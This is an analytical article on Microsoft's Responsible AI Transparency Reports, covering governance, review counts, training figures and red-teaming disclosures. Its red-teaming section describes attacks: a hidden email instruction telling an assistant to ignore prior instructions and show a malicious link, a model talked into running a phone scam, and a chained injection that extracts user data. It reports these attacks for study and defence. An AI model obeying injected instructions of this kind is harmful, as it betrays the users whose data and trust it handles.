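# Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports: what they disclose and whether outsiders can check them

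## Where the reports come from and what they contain

Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports describe how the company builds, tests, releases and monitors artificial intelligence. Microsoft has published three of them, in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026. "Responsible AI" is its name for the effort to keep its AI products in line with six principles it adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The effort covers the models Microsoft trains, the models from OpenAI and other developers that it offers through its Azure cloud, and the Copilot AI assistants it builds into its office software. Microsoft writes the reports about itself, and understanding them takes some knowledge of what it promised and of the internal rules and committees they describe at length.

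### The promise of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the US government announced voluntary AI safety commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) range from safety testing to research on problems such as climate change and cancer. Those about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model on the market at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. According to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

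Two of the eight commitments involve publication. The companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within that scope, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. They also agreed to disclose their safety and red-teaming procedures in these "transparency reports". (Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it do harm, to find its weaknesses.) Each report covers one model and comes out when the model does. The eight commitments don't include a yearly account of how a company governs AI.

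Microsoft made that promise separately. In a blog post of the same day, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the whole White House list and announced further commitments of Microsoft's own. A thirteen-page document dated 19 July, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023), sets out fourteen items. Under item 13, the company promised to publish a transparency report every year, telling the public about its AI policies and systems, the progress it had made, and its "performance" in managing AI safely and responsibly. Each report is to describe how Microsoft's governance systems work and develop, and to include case studies of responsible AI measures in practice. In a list of cybersecurity promises elsewhere in the document, Microsoft added that the report would contain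 cybersecurity information "as appropriate". It did not specify any figures that the reports would have to contain.

Microsoft's promise to publish an annual report went beyond its voluntary commitments to the White House, as a comparison of the two documents from July 2023 shows. Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said so in the first report's foreword, which they also posted on the company's blog as *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*. They described the promise as "a step that reached beyond the White House Voluntary Commitments". Compliance Week, a trade publication for compliance and audit staff, reported it that way, but other news coverage blurred the two sets of promises. *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024), published in Quartz, called the report "part of Microsoft's commitments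 after signing a voluntary agreement with the White House", and The Verge gave a similar account. Both suggest that the agreement required the report.

The mix-up is understandable because Smith's July post listed "the publication of transparency reports" among the practices that the White House commitments promote, and Microsoft then gave the same name to a different kind of document. The company also publishes Transparency Notes, which explain a single product's capabilities and limits to the customers who build on it. The relevant promise for the annual reports is number 13 on Microsoft's own list.

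### The three reports

Microsoft published its first report on 1 May 2024, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and its second on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*. The web record for Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is dated 1 September 2026. By these dates, the second report came more than thirteen months after the first, and the third more than fourteen months after the second.

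Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) and *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* follow the same plan. Their sections cover, in order, how the company builds generative AI, how it makes decisions about releases, what tools and documents it gives customers, and its research and work with outside groups. The headings refer to generative "applications" in 2024 and to "systems and models" in 2025, a wider scope that includes the models underlying the products.

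Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is organised differently from the earlier reports. It opens with five trends that, in the company's view, affected its programme over the year: fast but uneven adoption of AI, the spread of agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps), growing misuse for fraud and cyberattacks, people's use of chatbots for personal support, and new regulation. One long section now covers both building and releasing AI. A new section covers Microsoft's own use of AI, and the material on customer tools has moved into a section on the wider AI "ecosystem". All three reports contain case studies of individual products, though in 2026 Microsoft put some of these studies on separate web pages.

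AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* says the first report is 40 pages long. The other page counts below follow the reports' own numbering.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword signed by | Brad Smith, vice chair and president; Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer | Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president; Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton |
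| Length | 40 pages, with sources from page 37 | 67 pages, with footnotes from page 62 | 61 pages before the endnotes |
| Main period | Calendar 2023, with some events up to March 2024 | Calendar 2024, with some events up to April 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 for release reviews; calendar 2025 for red teaming and reported security issues |

The periods need watching, above all in the third report, where figures a page or two apart may cover different stretches of twelve months.

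### The Responsible AI Standard

Most of the activity described in the reports stems from the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns the six principles into requirements for Microsoft's teams when they build AI. One requirement is an impact assessment. At the start of development, a team must write down what harm its product might do, to whom, and how the team will prevent it.

Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI products, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on systems that remember past conversations, operate a computer for the user or act with increasing independence. In the same period it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy on dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models.

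Microsoft rewrote the whole Standard during the year before the third report. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, Microsoft reported in 2026, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter applies to AI that Microsoft makes, including custom systems for individual customers. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, applies when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, inside or outside Microsoft.

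The requirements in the Developer Chapter depend on what a team is building. Models, platform services (the tools developers use to build and run AI products) and finished applications each have core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or likely uses call for extra precautions. If so, scenario requirements also apply. There are scenarios for frontier models, agents and "sensitive interactions", meaning open-ended conversations in which a user might become emotionally attached to the system.

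For example, a team making a chatbot that remembers personal details would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for sensitive interactions. If the chatbot could also take actions by itself, the agent requirements would apply too. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the third report, explains that this design allows the scenario requirements to change as capabilities and risks change, while the core requirements stay in force for everyone.

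### Who runs the programme

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, is the central policy team. It writes the rules, assigns roles and advises other teams on legal requirements. It also runs the Sensitive Uses programme, a further review for AI that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

Microsoft described in 2025 how it makes a new rule. The office first decides what needs a policy, drawing on new regulation, release reviews, red-teaming results, product plans and incidents. It then consults researchers, engineers and lawyers on the text. Meanwhile, a separate engineering group develops the tools and technical instructions that teams will need to comply. The office and its partners present the rule and the tools together to the engineering teams before launch.

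The Responsible AI Council sits above the office. It is led by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents, each accountable for whether their part of the company follows the policies. Each has a division lead who handles the daily work, and "champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular progress updates and gives guidance.

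The reports also often mention two older groups. Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers formed in 2017, advises on the science. The AI Red Team, formed in 2018, attacks Microsoft's own systems to test them and works independently of the product teams responsible for them. All of these bodies, from the champions to the board committee, are part of Microsoft.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

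The reports arrange much of their material under four verbs that Microsoft took from the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the framework as a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, and Microsoft contributed to the consultations on it. To *govern* is to set policies and assign responsibility, and to *map* is to identify and prioritize risks. To *measure* is to test how often a problem occurs and how well the safeguards work, and to *manage* is to reduce the risk before and after release.

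Microsoft's 2024 report describes a chatbot that answers employees' questions about workplace benefits. If an employee asked it about a colleague's performance, about which it has no information, it might give a plausible but false answer. Of the four functions, govern covers the rule that teams must look for such problems before release, and map covers identifying this one. The team would measure the problem by asking the chatbot many such questions and counting the invented answers. To manage it, the team could block the chatbot's access to private data, base its answers on the right documents, and instruct it to decline questions outside its subject. The functions form a cycle, so a user's complaint after release would send the team back to mapping.

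Microsoft sometimes puts the same work under different headings from one report to the next. The first two reports describe red teaming mainly under "map", as a way of discovering risks, while the third describes the AI Red Team's work mainly under "measure". The third report also has separate headings for the release decision and for what happens after release, neither of which is a NIST function.

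### Counts, findings and outside checks

The figures in the reports look alike but are of different kinds. Many are activity counts, which measure how much work Microsoft did. In 2026 Microsoft reported that 99 percent of employees had completed a conduct course in which responsible AI was a prominent topic, and that it had carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI release reviews in a year. In a release review, internal experts check a product, feature or model before it is released.

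A finding is something the work uncovered or changed, such as a vulnerability, an error rate before and after a repair, or a launch that reviewers held back. In the 2024 report, for example, Microsoft reported that changes to the safeguards in Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, raised the accuracy of citations from 85 to 90 percent.

Outside checks come from people who do not work for Microsoft. They may test a product, score Microsoft's disclosures, or examine a claim or a management system against a stated standard, which auditors call assurance. For example, Microsoft holds certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and its Foundry platform under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside check can also be part of Microsoft's own disclosures. When an outside firm tests a Microsoft product and Microsoft publishes a summary, the reader has only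 Microsoft's account of the result.

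## Counts of staff, training, tools and release reviews

Most of the governance figures Microsoft publishes are counts of people who work on responsible AI, employees who complete a course, tools available to customers, and products that come up for review before release. The table below gives the main ones. A dash means Microsoft gave no such figure in that report's chapters on governance, releases and customer tools.

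| Figure | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI community | 350, rising to over 400 in late 2023 | – | – | Stopped after 2024 |
| Responsible AI champions | Over 140 | – | – | Stopped after 2024 |
| Employees who completed the business conduct course | 99% | 99% | 99% | Continues |
| Responsible AI tools for customers | 30 | 30 | – | Stopped after 2025 |
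| Features in those tools | Over 100 | Over 155 | – | Stopped after 2025 |
| Transparency Notes since 2019 | 33 | 40 | – | Stopped after 2025 |
| Generative AI review cases | – | Over 1,300 (calendar 2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) | Began in 2025 |
| Sensitive Use cases in the period | 300 (calendar 2023) | – | Over 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) | Missing in 2025 |
| Sensitive Use cases since 2019 | Over 900 | – | Over 1,900 | Missing in 2025 |
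| Generative AI's share of Sensitive Use cases | Nearly 70% | 77% | – | Stopped after 2025 |

Only the training rate appears in all three reports, and it is the same in each. Every other series stops, starts late or skips a year. Microsoft does not mention these gaps in the chapters where the figures used to appear.

### Staff

In 2024 Microsoft reported that its responsible AI community had grown from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, a rise of 16.6 percent, which implies a total of 408. More than half of them, at least 205 people, worked on responsible AI full time, and the others combined it with another job. The company also had over 140 champions in its product groups, more than 50 of whom had joined the programme in 2023.

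The headcount includes community members who worked in research, policy, engineering and sales, and Microsoft did not say how many of them reviewed products. It said it had added full-time staff to assess whether products were ready to launch, but did not give the number. The community can also grow without hiring, because senior leaders choose champions from among their existing employees.

In the next two reports, Microsoft described the community but did not give its size. In 2026 Microsoft wrote that it had invested more in the staff who build custom AI systems for customers, but it did not say how many there were. The last published headcount is therefore from the end of 2023, and all the published counts of generative AI reviews cover later periods.

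### Training

The 99 percent figure refers to a course on business conduct that every employee must take. Microsoft first gave the figure for 31 December 2023 and said the figure covered the course's responsible AI module. The second report gave the same figure for 22 January 2025. When Microsoft gave the figure a third time, it didn't include a date.

Because the course is compulsory, the 99 percent completion rate mainly measures how well Microsoft gets employees to finish required training. It shows that almost all employees have been told about the rules, but not whether they understood them, and it has almost no room to improve. Microsoft reported no test results and no evidence on whether employees raised more concerns after the course.

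The figures for optional training change their unit from year to year:

- For 2023, Microsoft counted more than 100,000 employees at conferences and events about AI in general.
- For 2024, Microsoft counted 6,798 attendees at seven sessions on responsible AI, and another 1,020 people at a live event late in the year.
- For the months since January 2026, Microsoft counted more than 4,000 attendees at over 45 sessions.

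The first number covers a much wider subject than the other two, so the numbers are not evidence of a collapse in interest. The sessions also differed in kind, averaging about 970 people each in 2024 and about 90 in 2026.

One training figure from 2026 is more informative because it concerns a particular skill. Microsoft reported that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for agents, which involves working out in advance how an attacker could abuse a system, for instance by planting false information in an agent's memory. Microsoft had just added these threat-modelling techniques to its security rules and to the Responsible AI Standard, so the workshops prepared engineers for something they now had to do. Microsoft gave no figures on how well they then did it.

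### Tools and documents for customers

Microsoft said in 2024 that it had released 30 responsible AI tools with more than 100 features. Customers use these products, such as filters for violent content, to test and protect their own AI systems. Quartz reported in a headline that all 30 were released in the past year, but Microsoft's statement gives no time period.

A year later Microsoft again reported 30 tools, now with more than 155 features, 42 of them released in 2024. Subtracting 42 from 155 leaves 113, which is consistent with the earlier "more than 100". All the reported growth was in features, so it depends heavily on what counts as a feature, a term Microsoft did not define. The same report listed 19 functions of one product, Azure AI Content Safety, ranging from detecting self-harm content to a setting for response speed. Microsoft marked eight of them as previews, which are not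 yet fully released. If each function counts as a feature, this one product could account for about an eighth of the total.

The 2026 report has no total for tools or features. Microsoft instead described new tools individually, including ASSERT, which turns a written policy for an AI agent into tests, and RAMPART, which developers can use to rerun known attacks whenever they change their software. These descriptions are arguably more useful to a customer than a total because they explain what each tool does, but they don't continue the series of totals from earlier reports.

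There is little evidence that anyone uses the tools. Microsoft shares open-source code on GitHub, where users can star a project to show interest. PyRIT, a red-teaming tool released in February 2024, had 1,100 stars in the first report and over 2,500 in the second. Microsoft also reported more than 4,700 downloads a month for another free package, the Responsible AI Toolbox. It gave no comparable figures for its paid products, which seem to contain most of the 155 features.

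The number of Transparency Notes rose from 33 in the first report to 40 in the second. In 2026 Microsoft reported a different kind of document, the "application and platform card", and said it had published 20 since January. A card contains much of the same information as a note and also lists which precautions are Microsoft's responsibility and which are the customer's. Adding the 20 cards to the 40 notes could count some services twice, because some cards may cover services that already had a note.

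### How a product reaches a review

Microsoft runs two reviews before release, and a product may need both. In the generative AI release review, a team first assesses the risks itself and decides how to address them. Microsoft said in 2024 that senior experts then check the team's tests and safeguards and may recommend or require more before launch. If they find gaps, they agree on further measures with the team and its leaders.

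The Sensitive Use review applies to AI of any type, generative or not. What triggers it is the harm that could follow from a system's foreseeable use or misuse. Microsoft gave an example for each of its three criteria:

- *Legal status or life opportunities:* a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- *Serious physical or psychological injury:* a system that warns of danger in a factory.
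- *Human rights:* cameras with image recognition in a public space, which could restrict the right to assembly.

Employees must report any project that meets one of these criteria. In the case Microsoft described in 2024, a product team noticed during its impact assessment that its project might qualify, and submitted it. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that the project qualified, worked through the risks with the product team, and helped it choose safeguards. A panel of specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security also considers cases with a particularly high impact. Reviews often lead to requirements beyond those in the Standard.

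Both reviews depend on someone noticing that a product needs one, and Microsoft has gradually moved that step into software. In 2024 it launched an internal tool that puts the Standard's requirements into one workflow. When the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft used its central tools to send engineering teams questions to find out whether any existing system came close to a ban. Experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones. The questions stayed in the tool for new projects.

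By 2026 a questionnaire had become the entry point for generative AI reviews. An employee answers a small number of factual questions about the product, Microsoft reported, and the tool then routes it automatically to the requirements for its level of risk. A team adding a summary button to a calendar might answer that the feature only reads text and takes no action. A team building an agent that sends emails would answer differently and would presumably have more to do. (The example is invented, since Microsoft did not publish the questions or the risk levels.)

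An employee with no training in AI risk can answer a factual question such as "Does the system send messages?", which also leaves less room for wishful thinking than "Is the system high-risk?" But the people answering want to launch the product, and a wrong answer could lead to too light a review. Microsoft said it had added quality checks to make sure assessments fit the product. It did not say how many products those checks had moved to a different level, or how many cases were initially at each level.

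### The missing half-year

Microsoft changed the period its review figures cover. In 2025 it counted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for calendar 2024, and in 2026 it counted nearly 2,500 for July 2025 to June 2026. Neither count includes reviews from January to June 2025.

The change also makes growth look faster than it was. The second figure is about 92 percent higher than the first, but the two periods start eighteen months apart, so growth averaged about 55 percent a year, which is still rapid.

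For Sensitive Uses a reader can partly fill the gap, because Microsoft twice gave a running total. The programme had received over 900 submissions since 2019 according to Microsoft in 2024, and had processed over 1,900 according to Microsoft in 2026. The later total includes over 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. The cases in between are therefore:

1,900 − 900 − 450 = 550

If the first total ran to the end of 2023, these 550 cases belong to the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025.

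| Period | Sensitive Use cases | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550, by subtraction | About 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | About 38 |

If the pace was even, about 180 of the 550 cases would fall in the missing half-year. If the programme had already reached its later pace by January 2025, the number would be about 225, leaving 325 for 2024. A reasonable guess is around 200.

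It is only a guess, because all three inputs are rounded down and Microsoft did not date the total of 900. If each input could be up to 49 higher than stated, the true remainder is between about 450 and 600. Some of the material in the 2024 report runs to March of that year, and if the total does too, the 550 cases fall within fifteen months. That would be about 37 a month, nearly the pace of the latest period, so most of the growth would have come earlier than the table suggests.

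Microsoft reported that generative AI made up 77 percent of Sensitive Use cases in 2024, but it did not publish the number of cases. The calculation above gives a total of about 325 to 370, of which about 250 to 285 would have involved generative AI. In 2023 the figure was about 210 of 300. Based on these estimates, the whole increase came from generative AI, while cases about other kinds of AI stayed level or fell slightly.

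The same calculation isn't possible for generative AI release reviews, because Microsoft has never given a running total. If the pace in early 2025 was between those of the two published periods, there were between 650 and 1,250 reviews in the missing half-year, a range too wide to be of much use.

### Thirty percent of what?

The third report contains two versions of one statistic. In the summary that opens the chapter on building and releasing AI, Microsoft wrote that 30 percent of its nearly 2,500 generative AI releases "were related to agentic AI". In the chapter on trends and the detailed account of Sensitive Uses, it gave the figure as over 30 percent of about 450 Sensitive Use cases.

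Thirty percent of 2,500 is 750 releases, while thirty percent of 450 is 135 cases. Both statements could be true if agents made up a similar share of each group, but a slip in the summary seems more likely, because the detailed account of Sensitive Uses explains what the category includes (agents that operate a computer, other agentic products, and autonomy in office software), while the detailed account of generative AI reviews does not mention agents. Until Microsoft clarifies, the safer reading is that about 135 Sensitive Use cases involved agents and that the share among all releases is unknown.

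The same report does not make clear what counts as a "case". Microsoft described the 2,500 variously as cases that teams submitted for guidance, reviews it conducted, and releases it assessed. These totals could differ, because a team can submit a product and later abandon it, and one product can come back several times. In 2025 Microsoft said that many cases came from teams switching an existing product to a newer model or adding languages, so the number of distinct products is probably well below 2,500. Readers also can't add the counts for the two kinds of review, because a generative AI product that meets a Sensitive Use criterion may appear in both.

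### What the counts are good for

Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. A company cannot handle that many with an occasional committee meeting, so the figure is fair evidence that review is a routine part of releasing software at Microsoft. Microsoft said that it wrote standard instructions and enlisted a wider network of employees to prepare teams for review because of the high volume of cases in 2024, and the new questionnaire is a natural next step.

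Microsoft reported that nearly 30 percent of the latest Sensitive Use cases, or about 135, were systems it built for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21 percent (roughly 28 cases) concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 10 percent (roughly 13) concerned financial services. A hospital considering such a system can infer that Microsoft's reviewers see a few dozen projects like it each year, and can expect them to know the usual problems, such as doctors who rely too heavily on the system's answers.

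The review counts would be more informative alongside a current staffing figure. If all of the 205 or more full-time staff of late 2023 had done nothing but generative AI reviews, each would have handled about six cases in 2024. With the same number of staff, each would have handled nearly twice as many in the latest period. Many of them do research or build tools, so the actual reviewers must have a heavier load. A company can manage such an increase by hiring more reviewers, spending less time on each case, or having software handle the simple ones. Microsoft has described using software this way, but without a headcount since 2023, outsiders cannot tell how far it has also hired reviewers or reduced the time spent on each case.

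A more basic problem is that Microsoft reported how many cases teams submitted but not how many they should have submitted. If 2,500 products and features were reviewed, the published figure would be the same whether 2,500 or 4,000 had needed a review, though in the second case 1,500 would have been missed. Growth in the number of cases is also ambiguous. It can mean that Microsoft released more AI, that it widened the rules, or that more teams followed existing rules, and only the last is an improvement in governance. Microsoft may be able to work out how many cases teams should have submitted, because it mentioned that it keeps inventories of its AI models and services.

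### Launches refused, delayed or changed

The governance and release chapters, opening summaries and case studies in Microsoft's three reports include no count of launches that the company's reviewers refused, delayed or changed.

The reports contain rules that could stop a launch. Microsoft stated that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed" under its Deployer Chapter, which covers other companies' AI applications. Experts in a generative AI release review and the Sensitive Uses team can both impose requirements before launch. One marketing team halts deployment of its customer service agent if the agent's answers fall below a set standard in automated tests. Microsoft gave no figures for how often any of these rules had applied. It also did not say how many existing systems it had to change after its survey on practices that the EU had banned.

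The case studies report that teams added filters, rewrote instructions to a model, or released a product to a small group first. They show that some products changed before release, but Microsoft chose which products to write about, so readers cannot tell from the case studies how often reviews lead to changes.

Reviewers may have refused some releases even though the reports give no figure for refusals. When a review begins early in development, there may be little left to refuse at the end, because the team has already fixed the problem or dropped the idea. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the process works well or that the reviewers are too lenient. Separate counts of cases that passed as submitted, passed after changes, were withdrawn, or failed would be more useful than a count of refusals alone.

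Microsoft already collects some of the data this would require. It reported that since September 2024 an internal dashboard has tracked which teams across the company use the review tool and whether they have completed their requirements. In 2026 Microsoft described further work on tools that let its leaders follow compliance. It has not published even the share of products that had met every requirement by their launch date, which would be a better measure of adherence than the number of reviews.

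## Red-teaming figures and outside testers

Microsoft said in 2025 that, before release, its AI Red Team tests the systems and models the company considers riskiest, and that product teams also red-team their own products using the AI Red Team's tools and guidance. The published figures cover only the AI Red Team and count its "operations", a unit Microsoft has not defined in any of its three accounts of red teaming.

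| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Red Team operations | No figure | 67 in calendar 2024 | More than 100 in calendar 2025 |
| Stated coverage | High-risk generative AI applications | Copilots and models, among them all new Azure OpenAI flagships and all Phi releases | "Novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios" |
| Outside testers | A plan to build capacity | None mentioned alongside the operations | Ten general firms; eight specialist firms and government institutes |

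### Testing models and testing applications

In 2024 Microsoft described its AI Red Team's work but gave no figures for it. The team had started with security flaws and had recently begun to look for other harms, such as stereotyped content and failures that ordinary users run into by accident. It tested models on their own to learn what they could do and how people could misuse them. These findings help Microsoft design safeguards for products that use the models, and can inform later versions of the models. The team also tested applications by attacking the whole product, including its safeguards.

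*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the AI Red Team's own work, gives an example that shows why the second kind of test matters. A scammer emails a user whose AI assistant summarises their messages. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link. The attack works because the model can't reliably tell instructions from text it is only meant to summarise. But it also requires an application that passes strangers' messages to the model, so someone who tested the model alone could easily miss it.

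Microsoft said in 2024 that it had processes to ensure that experts independent of the product team tested applications it considered high-risk. It was also building capacity for outsiders to test highly capable models before release, in line with its White House commitments. These tests would cover particularly sensitive capabilities, including those related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Microsoft did not give a date for the tests or name any testers.

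### From 67 operations to more than 100

Microsoft says its 67 red-teaming operations in 2024 covered every flagship model it added that year to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every model it released in Phi, its own family of small language models. The team also tested new kinds of systems, such as those that turn text into video.

Microsoft's claim to have tested every flagship OpenAI model and every Phi model it released in 2024 would be false if it had missed even one. An outsider can list the Phi models and ask whether each was tested. The OpenAI part is harder to check because Microsoft did not say which models count as flagships. Microsoft made no such claim about the models from other developers that it offers through Azure.

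Microsoft did not repeat the "every model" claim in 2026. It reported more than 100 operations in 2025 and wrote that testing had "increased 1.5x", meaning that the number grew by about half from 67. The report's case studies don't show whether the 2024 coverage continued in 2025. Microsoft wrote that the AI Red Team helped to identify the risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. In the case study of its MAI-Image models, which generate pictures, it mentioned adversarial testing but not the AI Red Team. Microsoft may have stopped testing every new model centrally, or it may just have left out the claim.

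In 2024 Microsoft counted more than 1,300 generative AI release reviews and roughly one AI Red Team operation for every 20 of them. Reviews then grew by an average of about 55 percent a year and operations by about 50 percent, so the central team roughly kept pace with releases, though it still red-teams only a small share of them. That may be reasonable, because many reviews concern minor changes such as an added language, but it means that product teams probably do most of Microsoft's pre-release red teaming, and the reports give no figures for that work.

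### What counts as an operation

The reports don't give the typical length, staffing or depth of a red-teaming operation, so one could be two people working for a week or ten people working for three months. The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues doesn't either, but it has the best public description of what the team does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues counted over 80 red-teaming operations covering more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024, an average of about 1.25 products per operation. A product can also go through several rounds of attack and repair, as the Phi-3 models did, and it is unclear whether each round counts as a separate operation.

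The paper's total is a little surprising given Microsoft's figure of 67 operations for 2024. If the team spread those evenly over the year, it had completed 50 to 56 by some point in October, which leaves only about 25 to 40 for 2021, 2022 and 2023 together. The workload may have jumped, as Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that the growing number of products had made fully manual testing impractical. But the two counts may also use different rules, and nobody outside Microsoft can rule that out without a definition.

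To plan an operation, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it, chooses a harmful outcome to prevent, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers describe each attack by listing the system, the person they are imitating, the methods, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The person they imitate may be a criminal or an ordinary user, such as someone in distress who turns to a chatbot for support.

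The examples in the paper differ enormously in scale and subject:

- To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.
- In a video-processing service, testers found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. This was a familiar kind of software flaw, and the service fixed it by updating and isolating the component.
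- To study fraud, testers persuaded a language model to accept a scam as its goal, then connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim.
- In a longer attack, testers used prompts in less widely used languages to discover a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data.

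An annual total gives all this work the same weight, so a year with many quick checks could produce a higher figure than a year with a few long investigations, even if the investigations found more serious problems. The team's PyRIT software can also generate attacks and score the responses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with a major shift away from fully manual testing. The rise from 67 to more than 100 could come from a larger team or from faster operations.

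An operation doesn't seem to end in a pass or a fail either. The AI Red Team's job is only to find risks, and product teams have to fix them. If testers find nothing, the product may be robust or the testers may have missed something. If they find ten problems, a reader needs to know how serious those were and whether the product team fixed them before launch. Microsoft's three accounts of red teaming don't give the number of findings, a breakdown by severity or a list of the systems tested.

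Microsoft could probably publish the number of findings at each severity level, and the share fixed before release, without helping attackers, because these figures need not describe any particular attack. Readers would learn much more from them than from the number of red-teaming operations. Microsoft already has a public "bug bar", a document that sets severity levels for common AI vulnerabilities and content problems. In 2026 the company also wrote that its internal tools were giving managers a better view of adversarial testing, among other things.

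The lack of a common unit extends beyond Microsoft. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined cases from the AI industry and surveyed the research literature, and concluded that it was still unclear what AI red teaming means. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but said that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verged on "security theater". They also drew up a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, listing as an open question how to standardise red teaming so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly.

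### Who tests from outside

By 2026 Microsoft had given figures for the outside testing it had planned two years earlier. It also reported several research partnerships, some with names that sound like testing programmes. The table lists the testing and the partnerships separately.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Kind | Results in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming | In-depth assessment of Microsoft's AI | Product testing | None |
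| Eight specialist firms and government research institutes | Assessment of severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Product testing | None |
| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute | Evaluation of Microsoft's models and systems; research on testing and security | Both | None |
| Agreements with Australian and Singaporean government bodies | Research on emotional dependence, agent security, Southeast Asian languages and other subjects | Research | None |
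| External Red Team Alliance | Unrestricted funding for 18 university labs | Research funding, with red teaming planned | None |
| Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge | Attacks on a simulated email assistant | Research | A public set of over 200,000 attack prompts |

The ten general firms and the eight specialist bodies are the clearest cases of product testing, because Microsoft wrote that it worked with them to assess its own technologies. It did not name them or say which products they tested, how many tests they ran, how much access they had, or whether they finished before release. The eight include both private firms and government institutes, so readers can't tell how many of the testers were public bodies.

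Microsoft's AI Red Team often uses one AI model to judge another's answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model may give instructions for making a toxin that look alarming but would fail in a laboratory, and it takes an expert to notice. In several operations, the team had to bring in experts to assess content that neither the testers nor the AI judges could.

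The two government agreements that Microsoft announced in a May 2026 blog post cover both testing and research. Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It wrote that under these agreements qualified evaluators with national security expertise "can help examine" how its models and systems respond to attempts at misuse, but it did not report a completed test under either one. The research with the US center is on better methods for testing AI under attack, and the work with the UK institute covers cybersecurity and the reliability of agents.

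Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) funds 18 university labs on six continents, but for now they should be counted as recipients of research grants rather than as outside testers. In its chapter on product evaluation, Microsoft described EXTRA as a network of researchers, practitioners and regional specialists who can take part in red teaming "going forward". In its chapter on research, it described the labs' current funding as unrestricted, which normally leaves a lab free to choose its subject. Microsoft did not say that any of the labs had agreed to test its products.

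The prompt injection challenge did produce public evidence. In prompt injection, as in the email example above, someone slips instructions into text that an AI system reads. More than 800 participants attacked a simulated email client, and Microsoft compiled their attempts into a dataset that any researcher can download. The data are useful for building defences, but they don't show how well a Microsoft product resists attack, because the target was a simulation.

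On the product tests, the report discloses only that outsiders did some testing. Its endnotes cite Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and the blog post about the government agreements, but no test results. Microsoft or the testers may have published findings elsewhere, such as in the documentation for a particular model.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

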